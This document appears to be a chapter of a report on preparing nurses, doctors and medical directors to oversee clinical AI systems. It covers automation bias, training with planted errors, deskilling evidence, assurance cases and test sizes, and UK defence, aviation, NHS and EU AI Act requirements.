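Extra information at the moment of decision may help trained doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

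The researchers tested the cues together, so either one might account for most of the benefit. They also planted the errors themselves, and language models may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes they tend to make. If so, the light could be green for a wrong answer. A hospital that uses such a signal should include at least one wrong answer marked green in its training.

### What to teach about one system

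Nurses can use a description of the patients a system misses more easily than its sensitivity. In the hospital's test on its own records, the ward system missed four of the 20 patients who deteriorated. Suppose two of the four were taking a drug that slows the heart, which hid one of the signs the software looks for, and a third patient's blood results arrived late. A nurse can remember both situations and watch for them.

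Nurses also need to know what an alert, or the lack of one, means. At the lower threshold, about one alert in seven was correct. Of the 886 patients without an alert, four deteriorated, or about one in 220. A nurse might reasonably find this reassuring, but less so for a patient who looks ill, because the rate is an average that includes patients who look well.

Suppose nurses were worried about three of the four patients the software missed and about 5% (44) of the 882 other patients without an alert. Of the 47 patients who worried a nurse without triggering an alert, three would then deteriorate, or about one in 16. That is lower than the rate after an alert but 14 times the average for patients without one. The absence of an alert is therefore no reason for nurses to dismiss their own worries.

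People also need a rule for when to check, because nobody can check everything. A nurse using the ward system could confirm the triggering reading at the bedside after every alert, and read the full record only when the patient's appearance doesn't match the alert. A doctor using a chatbot that suggests diagnoses could ask what they know about the patient that wasn't entered into the chatbot, such as that the patient is confused today or has stopped taking their tablets. Qazi's "contextual factors" were presumably often of this kind.

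### Practice with right and wrong outputs

A lecture on automation bias doesn't give people practice at resisting it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

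Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds without reliably knowing whether the change was an improvement. The researchers recommend that teachers go through the case with students afterwards. The exercise used a single case and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the lecture helped.

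The best evidence for telling people the right answer comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which Julian Berger and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026. The table gives the figures from their reanalysis of 74 studies, described earlier. Effects are again in standard deviations, and a positive effect means that people and AI together did better than the better of the two did alone.

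| Experiments | Results pooled | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The only effect clearly different from zero is the harm from explanations without feedback. When the AI gave explanations, the estimated difference between having feedback and not having it was large (0.60), but the interval runs from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

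Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants any feedback, and none randomly assigned who received it, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. The typical study also gave participants little chance to learn, with only one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Longer training might therefore have a larger effect than these studies suggest.

Nurses seldom get prompt feedback on real alerts, so their exercise should use old cases, in which the outcome is known. Eight cases would take about 25 minutes:

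| Software's output | What happened | What the nurse could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Deteriorated | Breathing rate had risen for four hours |
| Alert | Stayed well | The finger sensor had slipped |
| No alert | Stayed well | All readings were recent and steady |
| No alert | Deteriorated | The blood results never reached the software |
| Alert | Deteriorated | Patient looked well, but blood pressure was slowly falling |
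| Alert | Stayed well | A colleague had mistyped a blood result |
| No alert | Deteriorated | A heart drug was keeping the pulse slow |
| No alert | Stayed well | Patient felt dizzy, but only after standing up quickly |

The nurse first reads the patient's notes without the software's output and records whether to call a doctor. The nurse then sees the output and can look up more details, such as the time of a reading, before making a final decision. The trainer immediately reveals what happened and points out the clue before they move on to the next case. The cases should come in a random order.

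It isn't practical for nurses to make their own judgement before seeing a real ward alert, but it is easy with old cases. The order matters because clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view became noticeably more likely to defer to it, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Recording nurses' answers before and after they see the AI's advice also lets the hospital calculate how often they accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* similarly recommends combining independent first assessment with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice, though this is expert opinion rather than a tested programme.

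The software is right in four of the eight cases, so a nurse who always agrees or always disagrees with it scores four. Someone tossing a coin would get seven or more right only 3.5% of the time, which makes seven a sensible pass mark. But eight cases are too few to judge a nurse's ability, because one who gets 80% of such cases right in the long run would score seven or more only about half the time. A low score should lead to more practice on new cases and shouldn't go on the nurse's record.

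The exercise also misrepresents how often the software is right. Half of the alerts in the exercise are correct, compared with one in seven on the ward, and half of the patients without an alert deteriorate, compared with one in 220. A nurse could learn to trust alerts too much and the absence of an alert too little, so the trainer needs to end by presenting the ward figures.

To find out whether the exercise works, the hospital could train half the nurses a month before the others and test everyone on new cases before the second half is trained.

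### Loss of unaided skill

Staff who rely on a system for long enough may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Afterwards, the AI was on some days and off on others as part of a separate trial. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations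 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop in detection. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI), and that busier doctors may find less. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

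Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have been no busier overall, but their patients may have been different. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

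In the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, compared with 28.4% before it arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This makes the study harder to interpret, because a change in the patients or a general loss of attention among doctors who had got used to AI could have lowered the rates both with and without it. Advanced adenomas are rarer and more dangerous, and the number found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

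A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
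|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once the researchers accounted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

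Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once people stop using the AI. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. The Polish study is therefore more relevant to a hospital preparing for system failures, because its staff will have been using the system shortly before a failure and will expect it back soon.

Even if the six-point drop is real, the AI may still be worth using. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If both figures are right, a clinic would detect more overall than it would without AI if it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations (6.0 ÷ 14.1). The 8.1 may be too high, though. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in such trials did worse than usual without AI because they had become used to having it.

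The ward hospital should measure how well nurses spot deterioration unaided before the system goes live, because it can't recover that baseline later. It could then repeat the test every six months with a different set of past records. Routine results are too noisy to judge individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one, a clinic would need about 820 examinations in each period. A department might manage that many, but few individual doctors could.

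Staff also need to practise working through a system failure. In a simulated shift, the screens could go blank halfway through, leaving nurses to score patients on paper, decide whom to check first and tell the doctors that alerts have stopped. Turning off the alerts for staff on a real ward would be more realistic, but it would be safe only if a second team kept watching the alerts and could step in.

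New nurses who have only worked with the system may never have learned to work without it, so they need this practice most. But AI might also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the result.

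### Time, access and updates

A 20-hour course for 60 nurses would take 1,200 hours of staff time in total, or about 32 weeks of full-time work for one person. The eight-case exercise would take 25 hours in total for the same group. The hospital could reasonably give everyone the exercise and a short introduction to the system, and offer the long course to a few people who will teach others.

While a nurse does the training exercise, the hospital has to roster somebody to look after the nurse's patients, because a nurse who is also answering call bells will hurry through the feedback. Sessions on weekday afternoons miss the night staff, who have the fewest colleagues to ask when an alert looks odd.

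The Ministry of Defence nominates a person in each of its main organisations to ensure that everyone who works with AI has suitable qualifications and experience. A hospital could do the same, and the nominated person's responsibility should extend to agency nurses. Until an agency nurse has done the training exercise, a trained colleague could handle the alerts for their patients. This would be safer than locking untrained nurses out of the system, which would stop an agency nurse from seeing alerts on their first shift.

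Some updates make earlier training wrong. Suppose the hospital switches to the higher alert threshold described earlier, which gives fewer false alerts but misses more patients. Nurses should then take each alert more seriously than before, and be less quick to assume that a patient is well because there has been no alert. An update that only changes the colour of a button needs no training.

JSP 936 requires projects to involve users in testing software updates and retrained systems. Projects can use the same tests to design the refresher course. The hospital could run its eight cases, and a few hundred others, through the new version and look for outputs that have changed. If the new version handles late blood results correctly but has started missing patients with kidney disease, the refresher course might need only two new cases and a five-minute briefing.

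### Teaching authorisers to question evidence

When an AI system passes from one defence organisation to another, for example when it moves from development to operational use, JSP 936 requires the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer to understand and accept the risk of using it, so a signature alone is not enough. The ward hospital's medical director is in a similar position when a supplier hands over a finished product.

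The director needs enough statistics to judge how uncertain a test result is, but doesn't need to know how to build a neural network. If a supplier reports no serious errors in 100 test cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no serious errors in 100 cases (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That could mean 30 serious errors in 1,000 patients.

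Averages can mislead in a similar way. A system that is right for 97% of 900 younger patients and 77% of 100 older ones is right for 95% overall. The director should ask for the results by age, sex and ward, and for the number of patients behind each figure, since a rate of 77% based on 13 patients would mean very little.

Suppliers may also cite human oversight as a safeguard, for example by saying that "a clinician reviews every output". The director should ask how often clinicians caught wrong outputs in a test and how much time they had. The Pakistani doctors had taken a long course, had about 12 minutes per case and did not have to look at the AI's answer, but errors still lowered their scores.

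Directors can practise this as nurses do. The trainer could write a two-page test report with a few deliberate flaws, such as a missing comparison group or a test set with no patients over 80, and ask the director to list what they would send back to the supplier. The report should also contain some sound evidence, because a director who rejects everything would keep useful systems off the ward. The director could also take the nurses' eight-case test, preferably at the end of a long day.

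## Assembling the evidence for approval

A medical director who can find the flaws in a test report still has to decide whether the ward system may enter service, and may have to defend that decision months later to a regulator or to the family of a patient the system missed. Test results are little help unless someone has written down the claim each result is supposed to prove and what would count against that claim.

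### What the authoriser has to defend

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imagined programme to buy AI for military targeting. The buyers have to settle who is accountable for the system's use, what its intended use and limits are, what evidence would justify deploying it, and how people can supervise, override or disengage it. For the ward system, the answers could fit on one page:

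| Question | Answer for the ward system |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Alerting nurses to adult inpatients who may deteriorate within twelve hours |
| Limits | No evidence for children; tends to miss patients on drugs that slow the heart |
| Residual risk | About one patient in 1,000 deteriorates without an alert and without worrying a nurse |
| Human role | The nurse checks the patient and decides whether to call a doctor |
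| Who answers for harm | The supplier for software faults, the hospital for staffing and training, the director for permitting use |

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The figure in the table combines the hospital's own test, in which the software missed four of the 20 patients who deteriorated, with the earlier assumption that nurses were worried about three of those four. It holds only if nurses act on their worries and on all 16 correct alerts. If they ignored a quarter of those alerts, four more patients would go without help, and the residual risk would be five times as high.

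The answer about the human role is the hardest to check, although it is the easiest to write. In the targeting example, the Pentagon had extensive guidance on responsible AI, but its rules for buying software had no fixed mechanism for verifying, before the programme moved from planning to execution, that human oversight would work. A hospital that counts nurses' checks as a safeguard also has to test whether those checks work.

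### A fragment of an assurance case

An assurance case connects each piece of evidence to a claim. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology, names the parts as claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters. A defeater is a reason why the claim might be false even though the evidence is genuine. The ward system's case would have a main claim, that the system is acceptably safe on this hospital's general wards, and several smaller claims beneath it. One of those might look like this:

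| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Trained users correct at least 80% of wrong recommendations |
| Argument | The nurses, errors and working conditions in the test resemble those on the ward, so the correction rate should be similar |
| Evidence | Results of a test with planted errors; training records; a log of how busy the nurses were |
| Possible refutation | Nurses expected errors; the errors were unusually obvious; nobody tested the night shift; nurses rejected correct advice as well |

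Evaluators need to define what counts as correcting an error before the test begins. A nurse corrects a false alert by checking the patient and not calling the doctor, and corrects a missed case by calling the doctor without an alert. Dismissing a false alert without checking the patient would give the right result only by luck.

If the defeater is that nobody tested the system on the night shift, the hospital could repeat the test at night, restrict the claim to day shifts, or ask the director to accept the gap as part of the residual risk. If it restricts the claim, it also has to restrict the system's use to day shifts or find another safeguard for nights.

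Stating the claims first can save work by showing which tests are unnecessary. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, uses "assurance claims" to organise everything from the origins of the training data to cybersecurity test reports. It also treats assurance as continuing after the system enters service, so the ward's 80% claim would need new evidence if an update changed the kind of errors the software makes.

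Two competent reviewers may still disagree about whether an assurance case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that participants in the ExamAI project's workshops raised the difficulty of finding objective criteria for acceptability. They also discussed letting a supplier hide the inner part of its case to protect trade secrets. A hospital that accepts a case with a hidden part is trusting whoever has seen that part, and should find out who that was. The hospital can reduce disagreement over its own claims by setting the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

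### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the true correction rate is about 80% and the hospital wants to estimate it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of wrong recommendations it needs is

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 61.5, or 62.

The 62 errors have to be independent. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the hospital would need about 62 ÷ 0.05 = 1,240 ordinary cases to collect them. At three minutes a case, nurses would spend 62 hours on the test, almost all of it on cases where the software was right. The hospital therefore has to plant errors among a smaller number of cases.

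To test whether nurses notice the software's mistakes, the hospital can use mistakes the software has actually made. It can run the software on thousands of old records without nurses present and pick out the cases the software got wrong. These are better than invented mistakes, which may be easier to spot. The hospital should run the test on old cases or in a simulator, never by giving nurses false advice about a patient they are treating.

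The mix of errors in the test matters as much as the number. At the lower alert threshold, the ward system makes 102 errors per 1,000 patients, of which 98 are false alerts and four are missed patients. A test with 62 errors in those proportions would include two or three missed patients, and nurses could overlook all of them and still correct well over 80% of the errors. The hospital therefore has to report the two kinds of error separately. It also has to select missed patients deliberately, because collecting 62 of them from ordinary cases would take about 15,500 patients.

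A sample of 62 errors is also only large enough to estimate the correction rate. Showing that the rate is at least 80% requires a result well above 80%. If nurses correct 50 of the 62 errors (81%), the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 89%, so the true rate could easily be below the target. They would have to correct at least 56 (90%), which nurses with a true rate of exactly 80% would do only about 2% of the time. But nurses with a true rate of 90% would reach 56 only 57% of the time, so a good team has a fair chance of failing. With about 110 errors, that team's chance of passing rises to roughly 80%.

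Repeated cases from the same person are not fully independent. A careful nurse will probably catch most of their errors and a hurried one will miss most, so ten judgements by one nurse reveal less than one judgement by each of ten nurses. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.2, the hospital needs:

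| Errors per nurse | Multiplier | Judgements needed | Nurses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 75 | 38 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 100 | 25 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 149 | 19 |

Four errors per nurse is a reasonable compromise. The hospital could give 25 nurses 20 cases each, four of them containing an error, which would take each nurse about an hour. The equivalent pass mark would be about 90 corrections out of 100. The value of *ρ* is a guess until the hospital runs a pilot. The hospital should also spread the 100 judgements over many different errors, because a result based on the same four errors for every nurse would apply only to those errors.

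The other 16 cases identify nurses who reject every recommendation. Such a nurse would correct every false alert but make the system useless, so the assurance case needs a second claim, for example that users accept at least 90% of correct recommendations. Even with both claims, the test probably overstates the nurses' performance, because one case in five is wrong and they know they are being watched. Running it in the middle of a simulated shift, with telephones ringing, would partly address this.

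### The Ministry of Defence's requirements

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, is one of the more detailed public examples of how to build these matters into a project. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024 and is due for review at least every two years, so a team should check for a newer version before quoting paragraph numbers. A cover note describes much of the directive as an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Project teams that can't comply have to assess and manage the risk.

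Projects must use human-centred design throughout a system's life, including when it enters service and when it changes afterwards. They must identify the users, find out what they need, and turn those needs into requirements with acceptance criteria. For example, a project can test whether "nine out of ten nurses can name the reading that triggered an alert within 30 seconds", whereas "alerts should be clear" is too vague to test. "Users" includes maintainers and people whom the system affects, such as the patients in this example.

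Projects must also analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI in every mode of operation, and show that this leaves no accountability gap. On the ward, the software calculates the score, the nurse checks the patient and the doctor decides on treatment. This analysis might reveal that nobody is responsible for noticing when the software stops receiving blood results. Giving that job to "the user" would not close the gap if the nurse's screen doesn't show that the results have stopped.

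The directive is less demanding about explanations. It accepts that explaining an individual machine-learning decision can be difficult or impossible, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. Performance targets must suit the operating context. Where AI replaces or supports an existing method, the project must also consider that method's targets, and may be able to argue that the AI is at least as good. For the ward system, this would mean comparing nurses who have the software with nurses who don't, because comparing the software alone with nurses would leave out the people who use it. If the assurance itself is too uncertain, the project must not adopt AI.

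#### Responsible officers and risk referral

Each of the Ministry's main organisations has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that suitable assurance is in place for its AI projects. The organisations' boards send yearly statements of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance. The operator shares responsibility with others, and the governance chain has to name people responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data.

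The level of ethical risk determines who must approve a project:

| Risk rating | Where approval is referred |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate |

AI that helps apply force gets special attention, as do novel or contentious uses. If an AI system presents an unacceptable ethical risk, the project must safely halt its development or use until the risk is under control.

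The rating depends on residual risk, which the directive defines as the severity of the risk if the controls are in place and working as intended. The planted-error test matters because an untested assumption about users can lower both the stated risk and the rank of the person who accepts it. Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious errors a year and a project assumes that users will correct 95 of them. Five remain, and the decision may stay within the project's own organisation. If users correct only 60, then 40 remain, and the decision may have to be made at a much higher level.

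#### Progress since 2024

The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 defence organisations had nominated a senior officer by October 2025. The Ministry calls its progress "formative". More than half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. In their statements, all the officers named a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main difficulty.

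The report describes the officers' role as strategic and excludes certifying or assuring individual systems from it. But an officer who receives a transferred system still has to understand and accept its risk. The two roles are compatible if the project's own risk owner assembles the evidence and the officer reviews it, but the project should write down who does which. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has examined the claim about users.

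Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of the JSP 936 directive in 2026 and grouped the practical difficulties under eight themes, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, also lists human-AI interaction and reports their conclusion that the directive is a foundation which still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. The Defence AI Centre has also published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the Ministry of Defence expects suppliers to design, evidence and assure AI in practice.

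Contracts also need updating. JSP 936 advises teams buying a system to consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout its life. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) acknowledges that recent reforms have made buying faster, but recommends redesigning contracts to fit how AI works. Hospitals also need contracts that secure access, because without a right to see test results after an update, a hospital's assurance case may be out of date within months.

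The directive does not cover every use of AI. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November that the Ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. JSP 936 requires products made with AI to be labelled as such, but it excludes common office tools where the risk is low, so the lack of central tracking is not necessarily a breach. Without that tracking, however, the Ministry would find it hard to work out how often staff checks fail.

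### Aviation and health

In aviation, an independent authority judges the evidence. EASA moved from guidance towards rules in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The notice contains proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering technical assurance, human factors and ethics. They apply to systems that assist people or work in a team with them (Levels 1 and 2 in the scheme described earlier). EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper already covers Level 3.

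An applicant has to deal with several texts, some of which are still proposals rather than rules, so it should agree with EASA early on which text will apply to its product. The advantage of the EASA route over the defence route is that the person who accepts the evidence does not work for the organisation that wants the system.

The health service in England splits the work of assembling safety evidence between the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it. Under the clinical safety standard DCB0129, the manufacturer identifies hazards, records them in a log and writes a clinical safety case. Under DCB0160, the deploying organisation does the same for its own setting. Each needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training, to oversee the work.

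The split suits AI because many hazards exist only after installation. The supplier of the ward system could show that an alert appears within five seconds of a bad reading. Only the hospital can know that its nurses are at the bedside while the alert appears on a desktop at the other end of the ward. The hospital might record "nurse does not see alert" in its hazard log, with the location of the screen as the cause and sending alerts to a handheld device as the proposed fix. The planted-error test could then provide evidence that the change works. If the hospital copied the manufacturer's safety case, it would leave this hazard out.

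Neither standard is specific to AI, and following them does not replace medical device regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates devices in the UK, launched a regulatory "sandbox" called the AI Airlock in 2024. Developers and regulators use real products in it to find out what evidence AI devices need and where the current rules fit badly. Taking part does not amount to approval, so a hospital should not accept "tested in the Airlock" as a substitute for a safety case.

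### The EU AI Act

If the ward hospital were in the European Union, it would also have duties under the AI Act of 2024. The supplier would be a provider, which the Act defines as an organisation that develops AI systems or puts them on the market, and the hospital would be a deployer, which uses them in its work. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its requirements for aviation products apply mainly through aviation law, which is one reason for EASA's rulemaking.

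The 2024 wording of Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who work with AI know enough about it, given their experience and the context. In November 2025, as part of a package of amendments, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The provision was under negotiation in 2026, so an organisation should check its exact duty in the current consolidated text rather than in older training brochures. The ward's training needs would be the same under either version.

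The stricter requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks (Article 13). They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26).

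The 2026 amendments postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A hospital buying a system now will probably still be using it then, so it makes sense to ask the supplier for the Article 13 information in the contract.

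Article 14 requires a design that lets people catch errors, but doesn't specify how many they should catch. A stop button and a warning about automation bias might look like compliance. Since flawed advice misled even the trained doctors in Pakistan, an authoriser should also ask for a measured rate of how often users correct the system's errors.

### Where human factors get left out

Even projects about safe AI often neglect the people who will work with it. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects from a programme on assuring autonomous systems. Seven were in health and social care, four involved road vehicles, and the rest ranged from shipping to fruit picking. Only one had used a method for understanding the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, equipment, surroundings and organisation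 around the technology.

That project took AI for emergency calls that had been piloted in Copenhagen and adapted it for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The researchers observed the work and interviewed people, then used a standard model of healthcare work to see how the parts affected one another. From this, they recommended how to use the AI within the service as a whole. They also made a "people map" of everyone involved, and Preston and colleagues recommend that others do the same.

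The other projects had fairly ordinary omissions. A project on fruit-picking robots listed hazards and scored their severity, but it was unclear whether anyone had considered the whole system, so some hazards may have been missing. A project on AI advice for treating sepsis followed an established method for assuring machine learning, but could have looked more closely at the intensive care unit where doctors would use the advice. Another project called its framework for predicting when drivers would take back control of a car "human-centred". It involved users in the evaluation, but Preston and colleagues argue that studying one driver's interaction with the software is too narrow to count as human-centred.

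Some projects did better on particular points, such as consulting stakeholders, which was among the most common human-centred methods. One project surveyed medical staff, carers and potential users about a robot for assisted living, and another investigated the training healthcare workers would need to operate robotic assistants. These studies are useful, but a survey of what people want from a robot won't show what happens if it blocks a corridor during an emergency.

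The review has limits. Its three authors work at the University of York, whose centre for assuring autonomy grew out of the programme under review, and they are developing their own human-centred framework. They judged in hindsight where such methods would have helped, and did not show that the omissions caused harm. Some of the projects were also small studies that nobody intended to deploy immediately. Still, an authoriser could reasonably take the figure of one in 22 as a warning that a long safety file may contain very little about the workplace.

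For the ward system, the remedy could begin with an extra column in the hazard log to record who would notice each failure and what else they would be doing at the time. An entry such as "the night nurse, while caring for 14 other patients" would show the director that the safeguard needs testing.

### Whether assurance slows adoption

People who want AI in service quickly often see assurance as a delay. One interviewee in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) said that people in defence perceive assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and value it less than "running toward delivery". Others mentioned "box-ticking". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* partly attributes slow adoption in US defence to uncertainty over testing and assurance, though being unsure what evidence is needed is a different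 problem from having to provide too much of it.

The opposing argument is that assurance gives decision makers enough confidence to approve AI projects. The Ministry's 2025 report states that JSP 936 has let teams proceed with these projects more confidently. techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that early assurance makes rapid deployment sustainable. techUK is a trade association for technology companies, some of which stand to gain from selling assurance, and the Ministry was assessing its own policy.

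Karner and colleagues' study, published by the Alan Turing Institute in January 2026, supports parts of both positions. It combined a literature review with 15 interviews with government representatives and industry providers in defence, national security and policing. Interviewees said that JSP 936 had been useful in "anchoring and orientating" discussions, but they wanted more detail. One described the documentation for AI models in national security as "incredibly helpful" in a highly regulated environment. The intelligence agency GCHQ has released a tool for such documentation, in which each model gets a technical review and a policy review.

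The interviews also suggest that much of the delay comes from a lack of capacity. The study identifies shortages of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure as one of the most critical barriers to widespread AI adoption in the sector. Buyers are unsure which kind of assurance they need, suppliers can't see the data or the intended use, and there is no certification to show which assurance companies are good. Slow procurement adds to the delay, and one interviewee said that if the armed forces bought models the way they buy tanks, they would get "one model a decade".

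Both sides can be right, depending on the risk of failure. Suppose assurance takes three months, and without it a system has a one in four chance of a failure that takes a year to fix. The average delay without assurance is also three months (0.25 × 12), so skipping it saves no time, even before counting any harm to patients. If the chance of failure is only one in 20, as it might be for a tool that drafts rotas, the average delay is about two and a half weeks, and three months of assurance would be excessive. This is an argument for matching the effort to the risk, and for hiring enough assessors to avoid adding a six-month queue to a three-month assessment.

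None of these studies measured the effects of assurance. The Turing researchers did not compare how quickly assured and unassured systems entered service, how much people used them, or how many errors reached the people affected. In its report, the Ministry says that inconsistent contracts and a shortage of experts can lead to "lack of user adoption", but it gives no figures for adoption or for tools that went unused. The evidence that assurance enables adoption therefore consists mainly of the opinions of people who commission assurance, provide it or set policy on it.

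Better evidence would not be hard to collect. The Turing study suggests reviewing war games played with and without AI assurance. A group of hospitals could run a similar comparison by introducing the same warning system in a random order, half with the planted-error test and half with only the supplier's report. They would record the weeks until approval, the share of alerts that nurses opened three months later, and the number of wrong recommendations that nobody corrected. The hospitals without the test would still need their usual safety checks, so the comparison would measure only what the extra evidence about users adds.

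## Bringing the system into service in stages

The tests in an assurance case use old records and simulated shifts, so a system can pass them without having helped a real patient. The medical director can allow for this by approving the ward system one stage at a time and deciding beforehand what would stop the rollout.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who decides to go on | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
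| Silent running: the software scores real patients, but staff see nothing | Does it work on this hospital's live data? | Missed patients, false alerts and missing readings, by ward | Medical director, advised by the clinical safety officer | Accuracy below the agreed level |
| Supervised trial: a few nurses use it while a second team watches the same patients | Do nurses make better decisions with it? | Overrides, errors caught, time per alert, interviews | Medical director, advised by someone outside the project | Harm from wrong advice, or nurses who can't keep up |
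| Limited release: three wards, with no second team | Does it still help in ordinary work, including at night? | Use by shift, incidents, comparison with wards still waiting | Medical director, with the heads of the next wards | Falling use, or a failed practice shutdown |
| General use: every ward | Is it still good enough? | Weekly monitoring and regular audits | Medical director, at fixed reviews | Any result that crosses a limit for pausing |

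*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), divides the work differently, into pilot, managed beta, beta and live. A successful pilot shows that an idea is worth pursuing, but not that the system is safe with real users.

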